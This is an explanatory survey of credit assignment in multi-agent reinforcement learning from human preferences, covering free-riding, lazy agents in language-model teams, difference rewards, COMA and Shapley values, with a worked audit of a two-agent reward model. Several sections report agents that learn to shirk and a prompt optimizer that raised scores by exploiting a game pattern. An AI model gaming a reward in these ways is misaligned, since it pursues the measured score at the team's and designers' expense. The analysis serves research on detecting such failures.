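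Suppose a model multiplies one input per agent by a weight and adds the results. Agent 1 works by moving an arm slightly, which changes its input by 0.1. Agent 2 drives to the loading bay whenever agent 1 works, which changes agent 2's input by 1. Gradient descent from zero adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. Each agent's credit is its weight times its input, so the credits end up in the ratio 0.1² to 1². Agent 1 gets about 0.03 for working and agent 2 gets about 2.97 for being at the loading bay.

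Now suppose the designers subtract 0.1 for the energy agent 1 uses when it works. Training on the learned team reward then teaches agent 1 to stop:

| | Learned team reward | True team return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works, agent 2 is at the bay | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Agent 1 rests, agent 2 is at the bay | 2.97 | 0 |

The model still reproduces all the original labels, so checking it against them would not reveal the error. An evaluator who compared the new behavior with the old would prefer the old about 95% of the time, but two-phase training does not collect this comparison. Both agents here train on the same total reward, so sharing the team's reward does not prevent the failure.

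Single agents face a similar problem across time. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) point out that earlier methods did not determine which parts of an agent's behavior led the evaluator to prefer it. They blame this for poor reward functions and for the large number of labels these methods needed.

### When the evaluator does not see the harm

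Suppose agent 1 can take a shortcut that raises its own reward by 2 but blocks a teammate, whose reward falls by 3. An evaluator who judges only agent 1 prefers recordings with the shortcut 88% of the time, and agent 1's learned reward correctly shows a gain of 2. If agent 1 trains on that reward alone, it will take the shortcut, and the team's total reward will fall by 1. An evaluator who saw the effect on both agents would prefer recordings without the shortcut 73% of the time.

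If both agents have such a shortcut, their individual rewards are:

| | Agent 2 avoids the shortcut | Agent 2 takes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 avoids the shortcut** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **Agent 1 takes it** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by taking the shortcut whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right cell. An algorithm that found the exact equilibrium of these individual rewards would end up there, although both agents would get higher rewards in the top left.

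Giving each agent its own label does not solve the problem by itself. In the setting of Nika and colleagues, agent 2's labels would record its loss, but agent 1's reward would not include that loss. This is appropriate if the agents have conflicting interests, but not if they are supposed to be a team.

Adding up the learned rewards would remove the incentive, since the shortcut changes the total by 2 − 3 = −1. Mu and colleagues do add them up, and their Assumption 7 rules out such cases. They argue that evaluators who value collaboration are unlikely to prefer actions that seriously harm teammates. This is plausible only if the evaluators can see the harm. Suppose agent 1 gains 2 immediately and the teammate loses 3 ten steps later. A five-step clip would show the gain but not the loss, so even someone judging the whole team would prefer the shortcut 88% of the time. If no other clip shows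 the loss, the sum of the learned rewards will not include it.

### When the team is too far ahead

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a team that is 5 units better than its comparison is preferred 99.3% of the time. If one agent's shirking lowers the team's quality by 0.5 units, the team is still preferred 98.9% of the time. Against an equally good team, the same loss lowers the probability from 50% to 38%. The evaluator's choices therefore provide much less information about an agent's effort when the team has a large lead.

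The difference matters for the number of labels. With N labels and a probability p of winning, the standard error of the estimated lead is roughly 1/√(Np(1 − p)). To reduce it to 0.25, half the loss caused by the shirker, requires:

| Team's lead | Wins if everyone works | Wins if one agent shirks | Labels needed | Labels needed if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 64 | 79 |
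| 5 | 99.3% | 98.9% | About 2,400 | About 24,000 |

The last column uses the error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for human evaluators. Random mistakes do little damage when the teams are equal. With a large lead, they greatly outnumber the genuine upsets that would show how large the lead is. (The two columns of winning probabilities assume no random answers.)

A scripted evaluator that never errs would give the same labels until the team had lost its entire lead. The harmful shortcut could also go unnoticed, because it reduces the team's lead by 1, which would lower the probability of winning only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

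Once the learned reward is accurate, agents that train on it lose the full 0.5 when one of them shirks, so saturation no longer protects the shirker. Some methods for single language models instead train directly on the probability of winning. If the agents train this way, shirking lowers that probability by about 0.12 against an equal opponent but only 0.004 against the weak one. If effort carries a penalty of 0.05 on the same scale, the agent will make the effort against the equal opponent and shirk against the weak one.

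### The lazy agent in earlier experiments

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues described a "lazy agent" problem in teams trained on a hand-written team score. When they trained two agents as a single agent, one became active while the other did little. According to them, once one agent has learned something useful, the other's experiments tend to interfere with it and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

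They illustrate this with two football players who share the reward for goals. One player becomes a better scorer, so the team does worse on average when the other shoots, and the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. If the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead, even if practice would eventually make both equally good.

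This case is closer to the equilibrium selection problem. The reward is not wrong, and the weaker player's effort is not redundant, because the team could score more if both players learned to shoot.

Agents that each learn separately from the team's reward can also receive what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards, which come from a teammate's actions that they didn't observe. In their game Fetch, the team earns 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it delivers the item. If one agent makes a delivery out of its teammate's sight, the teammate still receives the 5 points and may credit them to whatever it was doing at the time.

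Value decomposition is meant to reduce such errors, and in a recorded game of Fetch, each agent's learned values generally predicted its own pickups and deliveries. But on a Fetch map with a single narrow corridor, the lazy agent problem returned when the two agents had separate networks. They learned the task perfectly when they shared network weights and each received a label for its role.

### A language model that stopped reasoning

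*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of a similar problem in a team of language models. The researchers studied ReMA, in which a meta-thinking agent plans how to solve a math problem and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and every message in a conversation receives the same credit.

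The paper uses no preference labels. Its training algorithm, GRPO, only compares the scores of several attempts at the same problem, although the paper expands the name as "Group Relative Preference Optimization" (the P usually stands for "Policy").

In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

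Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. A useful agent may also have low influence, for example when it correctly confirms a teammate's result. But together with the blank replies, the fall suggests that one agent was doing most of the work.

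The effect on accuracy was mixed. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of only three problems. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy was:

| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |

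Training therefore improved the team's average result even as one agent's influence faded, at least for the smaller model, where Zhang and colleagues tracked it. Comparing the team only before and after training would show progress, but not that a single agent trained alone did better.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training objective, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If two conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, conversations with replies that were blank or only summarized tended to be shorter, so the algorithm reinforced them more strongly.

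The paper also claims that shorter conversations are penalized less when the answer is wrong, but the formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger. The formula therefore favors short conversations only when they succeed, and this bias may explain laziness best on problems that the meta-thinking agent can solve alone. Removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

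### When helping a teammate is costly

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models help a teammate when doing so leaves the helper worse off. The experiment builds on a theory by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which an agent bears the full burden of its effort but receives only a share of the result. Suppose an effort lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and adds 3 to the team's output. The team gains overall, but an agent that receives half the output gets only 1.5 in return, so it does better by making no effort.

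In Malenfant's game, each agent must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by giving up a reward of 0.35 and incurring a fee. With a fee of 0.10, the helper loses 0.45. In a version with a scripted partner, the help adds 1 to the team's payoff, so the helper benefits only if it receives more than 45% of that gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost the same way, but Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off. All three understood the payoffs almost perfectly, so the difference lies in how they acted on them. The models received no training in this test, so it shows how they respond to stated incentives, not what joint training would teach them.

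Sol cooperated more when two copies of it played the full game. At fees between 0.15 and 0.30, each agent gains by not helping if its partner still helps, but both do better when both help than when neither does. Sol helped in 99% of episodes at a fee of 0.15 and in 70% at 0.30. It rarely helped at 0.40, but this is not free-riding, because at that fee both agents earn more when neither helps.

A second experiment shows how optimizing team success can make cooperation almost disappear. Malenfant used a program to rewrite the models' prompts to raise their game score. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents helped at their own expense fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, which made helping redundant. When Malenfant changed this pattern, team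 success fell to 12.5% under one alternative and 0% under another. The score came from a fixed formula, not from an evaluator's comparisons.

### Idle does not always mean lazy

The layout of a task can determine whether a second agent is necessary. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, described in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), both agents can reach all the ingredients and equipment. After training, one agent loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled the later steps. The other waited in 72% of its choices, but the team still scored well. In another layout, neither agent can complete an order alone, and the trained pair made 7.6 deliveries on average.

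In two other games from the same work, apparent laziness was useful. In Cleanup, three of seven agents collected no apples because they did the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, most agents waited while about two harvested, which kept the apples from running out. These agents trained on the games' own rewards, but someone comparing individual agents by the apples they collected could easily misjudge them.

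A team can waste most of its effort even when every member is active. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people often produce less per person in larger groups. It estimates that each member's efficiency in a group of N falls as N^(t−1). For debates between language models, t was at most 0.13, compared with 0.49 to 0.90 in three datasets on human groups. With t = 0.13, eight models together achieve about as much as 1.3 independent ones.

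The likely reason is that the models' answers were redundant, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.85. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models loaf as people do. This result concerns debate, not training on comparisons.

### Does a shared reward usually cause free-riding?

A shared reward can give credit to an agent that did nothing useful. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which three language models look for errors. One made only wrong claims but received the same team reward, 0.25, as the two that found a real error. The reward came from a score against known findings, not from preference comparisons.

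The problem should grow with the size of the team because each agent's reward also depends on its teammates' luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared the shared reward with an estimate of how much the outcome would change without a given agent. For one role, the shared reward was about 2.4 times as noisy as the estimate with three agents and about 11 times as noisy with nine. In large teams, an agent's training signal therefore depends very little on how well it did its own job. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes a similar argument about long conversations, though it doesn't derive an exact rate. Concern about free-riding also motivates methods such as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which estimate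 each agent's contribution.

However, teams can learn to cooperate without such estimates. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains language models on a collective reward and cites earlier successes with this approach. In StarCraft, agents that shared parameters but trained separately on the team's reward did as well as those trained with methods designed to divide credit. In hide-and-seek, agents with a shared reward developed a division of labor. *s³* (2026) also gives the same credit to every message, movement and private thought in a language-model team, based on how the team's result compares with those of other teams working on the same problem. If all the teams succeed equally, every action gets zero credit, so an idle agent has no incentive to become useful.

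A high team score doesn't show that every agent contributed. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a tool-using agent and a planning agent reached 96% accuracy on a path-planning task after joint training, and swapping their policies cut accuracy to 6%. *Stronger-MAS* concludes that the agents had learned complementary roles, but accuracy could also collapse after a swap if one agent had been doing all the work. The results from training the agents separately are better evidence that both contributed to the 96%. Those agents reached only 11% and 14.5% when tested alone, and 16% when combined.

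### What experiments with comparisons have measured

No published experiment appears to train a team from comparisons and then directly test whether a member free-rides. The available preference-based studies mostly report the team's return, sometimes with the accuracy of the learned reward.

Some of these returns still rule out an idle agent. In the switch task of Lin and colleagues, the team trained on GPT-4o's labels could reach the best possible return only if both agents did their part. Mu and colleagues used three agents and three landmarks in the Spread task, so an idle agent would usually leave a landmark uncovered. MAGPIE's good results therefore make complete idleness unlikely. But these tasks give agents little opportunity to free-ride, because the team needs every agent.

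The closest evidence of wrong credit comes from Kou and colleagues, who used scripted comparisons and knew which units had poor policies. A simple reward model gave many of those units more than an equal share of the weight. This checked the model's credit assignment directly, but it did not test whether the poorly performing units would contribute less after training on those weights.

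## How can misattributed credit be detected and corrected?

To check how much an agent contributed, you can replace its behavior with a default, such as standing still, rerun the episode and compare the results. Let R(a) be the team's return for the joint action a, and R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ) its return when agent i takes a default action cᵢ and its teammates act as before. The difference reward of agent i is

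Dᵢ(a) = R(a) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

In the game where only agent 1's work matters, suppose the default action is rest. If both agents are working, D₁ = 3 − 0 = 3 and D₂ = 3 − 3 = 0. A reward model that gave each agent half the credit would fail this test, even if it reproduced every label from teams in which both worked or both rested.

Agents can also train on their difference rewards. Suppose agent i switches from action x to action y while its teammates' actions stay the same. The term R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ) does not depend on agent i's action, so it cancels:

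Dᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) = R(y, a₋ᵢ) − R(x, a₋ᵢ).

When an agent changes its own action, Dᵢ and R change by the same amount, and in this sense the difference reward is aligned with the team's reward. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this is true whatever the default. The Nash equilibria, including the bad ones, are the same as when all the agents share R.

Individual rewards can add up to the team's reward without being aligned with it. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six drivers choosing between two routes. With three drivers on each route, every driver has a travel cost of 83. After a new road connects the routes, drivers who each minimize their own cost end up with a cost of 92 each.

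The first driver to use the new road lowers their own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the group's total from 498 to 524. Without that driver, the other five drivers' costs would total 393. The driver's difference reward is therefore −105 on the old route and −131 on the new one, so it correctly discourages the switch. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulated data networks, costs were up to 32% higher when each router minimized its own costs than when routers learned from estimated difference rewards.

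Giving every agent the team's full reward also aligns each agent with the team, but in large teams, difference rewards are usually much less noisy.

### Comparing the original with the rerun

An evaluator can supply the difference reward without knowing either return. Let τ be the original recording and τ₋ᵢ the rerun with agent i replaced. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

log [ P(τ ≻ τ₋ᵢ) / P(τ₋ᵢ ≻ τ) ] = R(τ) − R(τ₋ᵢ) = Dᵢ.

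If the evaluator prefers the original 73% of the time, the agent contributed about 1 unit. At 50% it made no difference, and at 27% its contribution was about −1 unit. These values are derived mathematically from the model, not measured experimentally, and are only as reliable as the assumption that evaluators follow it.

The evaluator only has to judge the team as a whole, so nobody has to decide whether a striker contributed more than a goalkeeper. The two recordings are also often similar in quality, which helps avoid saturated comparisons.

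In Mu and colleagues' idealized procedure, the evaluator also compares recordings in which only one agent's policy differs, but judges that agent's part instead of the team's result.

Large contributions take far fewer labels to measure than small ones. Getting the standard error down to half the size of the contribution takes about 20 labels for a contribution of 1 and about 1,600 for a contribution of 0.1.

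Chance can also distort the estimate. In the earlier example with workers who sometimes fail, the second worker adds 0.27 to the average return, but the 54% preference for the two-worker team corresponds to an increase of only 0.16. The formula applies to each pair of recordings separately, so evaluators would have to label each pair several times to estimate its log-odds, which could then be averaged over pairs.

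### Counterfactual baselines

Difference rewards require an extra simulation for each agent and a default action, which can be hard to choose. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both with a method called COMA. It trains a central critic to estimate the team's value Q(s, a), and calculates each agent's advantage as

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σₓ πᵢ(x) Q(s, (x, a₋ᵢ)).

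The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the average value of the actions x available to agent i, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

In the game where only agent 1's work matters, suppose agent 1 works half the time. Working then has an advantage of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and resting has an advantage of −1.5. Both of agent 2's actions have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't push agent 2 toward either one.

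An agent with a small COMA advantage can still contribute a lot to the team. If agent 1 already works 99% of the time, the advantage of working is only 0.03, even though the team would lose 3 if agent 1 rested. The difference reward measures that loss, while COMA's advantage shows how the agent should change its policy.

Subtracting the baseline makes training less noisy without changing the average gradient. If b is the baseline, its average contribution to agent i's gradient is proportional to

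Σₓ πᵢ(x) ∇log πᵢ(x) b = b ∇ Σₓ πᵢ(x) = b ∇1 = 0,

because b does not depend on the action the agent took and the probabilities always add up to one.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and produces one value for each action of agent i. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000, one for each joint action. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft maps with a hand-written team reward. Its average win rates were four to ten percentage points higher than those of an otherwise similar method that used the state's overall value as the baseline, though some of the confidence intervals overlapped.

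### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. Unlike difference rewards, which generally don't add up to the team's return, Shapley values do if that return is zero when every agent follows the default.

Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and that those who haven't joined follow the default. Each agent gets credit for how much the return changes when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If v(C) is the return when only the agents in group C act normally, agent i's value is

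φᵢ = Σ over groups C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in C join before agent i. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists two further properties. An agent that contributes nothing gets no credit, and agents that contribute equally get equal credit.

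The two measures differ when the agents' contributions depend on each other. In each of the following games, the team earns 3 when both agents work:

| | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1's work matters | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Either agent is enough | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Both agents are needed | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Difference rewards distinguish a team with a spare member from a team that needs everyone, while Shapley values are the same for both teams. However, difference rewards of 0 for both agents might suggest that neither is needed, even though removing both would reduce the team's reward by 3.

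Researchers have used Shapley values for training as well as analysis. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent a critic based on them, and *SHAQ* (2021) builds them into Q-learning. *SHAQ* proves that no agent then has an incentive to leave the full team, but only for convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The game where either agent is enough is not convex, because each agent adds 3 on its own and nothing once its partner is working.

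Unlike difference rewards, Shapley values are not always aligned with the team's reward. Suppose agent 2 earns nothing alone. Agent 1 can cooperate, which earns 3 with agent 2's help and nothing without it, or work independently, which earns 2 either way. Agent 1's Shapley value is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(both) − v(2)].

Agent 1's Shapley value is 1.5 if it cooperates and 2 if it works independently, so an agent trained on this value would choose to work independently and reduce the team's reward by 1. Its difference reward is 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it works independently, so training on the difference reward would favor cooperation, which is better for the team.

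Exact Shapley values also require the return of every possible group, which is 2ⁿ evaluations for n agents. Difference rewards require only n + 1:

| Agents | Evaluations for all difference rewards | Evaluations for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Sampling random orders of agents makes it practical to estimate Shapley values for larger teams. With 20 agents, 100 sampled orders need at most 1,902 evaluations.

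### Leaving out one language model

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar test to language models that answer questions with tools such as web search. A planner divides the question into subtasks, and workers carry them out. All of them are the same model with different instructions. To measure a worker's credit, the program masks that worker's part of the recorded conversation, keeps the rest and checks whether the team's answer is still correct:

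credit = R(full conversation) − R(conversation without the worker),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The paper describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is a difference reward. If two workers find the same fact and either report is enough, each gets a credit of 0 instead of its Shapley value of ½. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This discourages the planner from creating useless subtasks, but also from giving two workers the same subtask as a backup.

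On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy was 47.0% without these credits, 47.6% when only the planner received them, 48.0% when only the workers did, and 50.8% when both did. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best method that gave all agents the same reward. The rewards came from known correct answers, not from preference comparisons.

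The share of harmful calls to workers fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. The other 83% or so still had a credit of zero. Some of these calls may have been useful, since the credit is also zero when two workers duplicate each other's work or when the team gets the answer wrong with or without the call.

Masking one worker while keeping its teammates' messages also breaks the proof of alignment, because those messages may depend on what the worker did. Suppose a worker finds the answer and reports it early, and a teammate repeats it. The team still gets the answer right when the program masks the first worker, so that worker's credit is 0. If the worker reports only at the end, nobody repeats the answer and its credit is 1. The team does equally well in both cases, but the worker has an incentive to withhold the answer until the end.

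Wolpert and Tumer avoid this problem in theory by also resetting everything the agent's action would affect, but in practice they had to estimate what it would affect.

### Checks that rely on the learned reward

Calculating difference rewards from the learned reward takes less effort than asking an evaluator, but it can repeat the model's mistakes. In the loading-bay example, this method gives 0.03 for agent 1 and 2.97 for agent 2, the same wrong credits as before. Only real reruns, judged by an evaluator, would show that the correct values are 3 and 0. COMA has the same problem because its critic learns to estimate values from the same incorrect reward.

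Even a model that usually ranks recordings correctly can misjudge a single changed action. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted a standard reward model's predictions for a single simulated robot arm. The predicted rewards barely changed within a segment and differed greatly from the true rewards. A high return is also weak evidence that the credit is right. Gao and colleagues avoided a popular set of benchmark tasks because earlier work had shown that agents can achieve high returns there even with incorrect rewards.

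MAGPIE's safeguard against harm to teammates also depends on the learned rewards. It adds this penalty to the loss of agent i's reward model:

λ × max(0, R̂(rejected) − R̂(preferred)), with λ = 0.02.

R̂ is the sum of all the agents' learned rewards over the segment, and agent i's evaluator decides which segment is preferred.

The penalty can hide harm instead of correcting it. In the shortcut described earlier, agent 1 gains 2 units and its teammate loses 3. This lowers the estimated total by 1, so the penalty applies whenever agent 1's evaluator prefers the shortcut. The program can reduce the penalty by exaggerating agent 1's gain. If it adjusts only agent 1's model, the learned gain rises from 2 to about 2.18, and the team's estimated loss shrinks from 1 to about 0.82.

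With such a small λ, the distortion is slight. But if the reward models have missed the teammate's loss entirely, the estimated total rises by 2 and there is no penalty. The penalty only detects disagreement between an evaluator and the estimated total, and can't show which of them is wrong.

### What a replacement test requires

A replacement test requires returning to the same starting point and changing only one agent. Foerster and colleagues point out that this is possible in many simple simulations but not in StarCraft or the real world. Where this isn't possible, luck can account for part of the difference between two runs, so the test needs many more runs.

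An agent's difference reward also depends on the default action. Suppose two robots earn 1 for using the same door, and both go right. Robot 1's difference reward is 1 if its default is to go left, but 0 if its default is to go right. Both defaults keep the difference reward aligned with the team reward, but they compare the robot's action with different alternatives. "Do nothing" can also be an action that the critic has rarely seen. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes adjusting the default action during training so that the critic has enough experience to estimate its value.

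Teammates may react to the replacement, which can change the difference reward. Suppose agent 2 does all the work, and agent 1 takes over whenever agent 2 stops. If agent 1 can react during the rerun, the team loses no reward and agent 2's difference reward is 0. This tests whether the team can manage without agent 2. If the program instead replays agent 1's recorded actions, the team loses its entire reward and agent 2's difference reward is 3. This shows that agent 2 did the work in this episode. Neither method shows what the teammates would learn to do if agent 2 were permanently absent.

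Finally, evaluators may not notice small contributions. Mu and colleagues assume that evaluators can distinguish two segments if their returns differ by some minimum amount. If that minimum is 0.5 and five agents each contribute 0.4, replacing them one at a time seems to make no difference, even though together they contribute 2. Replacing several agents at once or showing longer recordings makes such contributions easier to see.

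### Auditing a two-agent team

Suppose the designers of the loading-bay team want to check its learned reward before training with it. Their program replaces one agent's actions with a default, which is resting for agent 1 and staying away from the bay for agent 2. It replays the other agent's recorded actions so that agent can't react. Agent 2 normally drives to the bay only when agent 1 works, so if it could react, replacing agent 1's actions would change both agents' behavior.

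An evaluator compares the original with each of three reruns, giving 200 labels for each pair. With made-up but realistic numbers, the results might be:

| Replaced agents | Preference for the original predicted by the learned reward | Observed preference for the original | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 51% | 190 of 200 (95%) | 2.9 |
| Agent 2 | 95% | 104 of 200 (52%) | 0.1 |
| Both | 95% | 191 of 200 (96%) | 3.1 |

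The estimated loss is the log-odds of the evaluator's choices, for example log(190/10) ≈ 2.9, with standard errors of about 0.3 for the large losses and 0.14 for the small one. The learned reward predicts almost no loss without agent 1's work and a loss of about 3 without agent 2's, so it credits the wrong agent. It correctly predicts the loss from replacing both agents, so comparisons between working and resting teams didn't reveal the mistake.

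The rerun with both agents replaced also checks for redundancy. If either agent alone were enough, the evaluator would have no preference when the program replaced only one, but would clearly prefer the original when it replaced both. Here the two individual losses add up to about the joint loss, so there is no sign that the agents duplicate or depend on each other's work. The Shapley values, about 3.0 and 0.1, lead to the same conclusion.

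To correct the reward, the designers add the 600 labels to the original data and refit the model. Unilateral coverage requires similar data, in which one agent at a time departs from the team's usual behavior. Agent 1's work changes its input by only 0.1, so the weight on that input has to increase from about 0.3 to about 30. The designers should therefore rescale the inputs or continue training until the loss stops falling.

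With the corrected reward and the energy penalty of 0.1, agent 1 gains about 2.9 by working, so it no longer learns to rest. After the agents train on this reward, the designers should repeat the test with new recordings, because the agents' contributions may have changed along with their policies.
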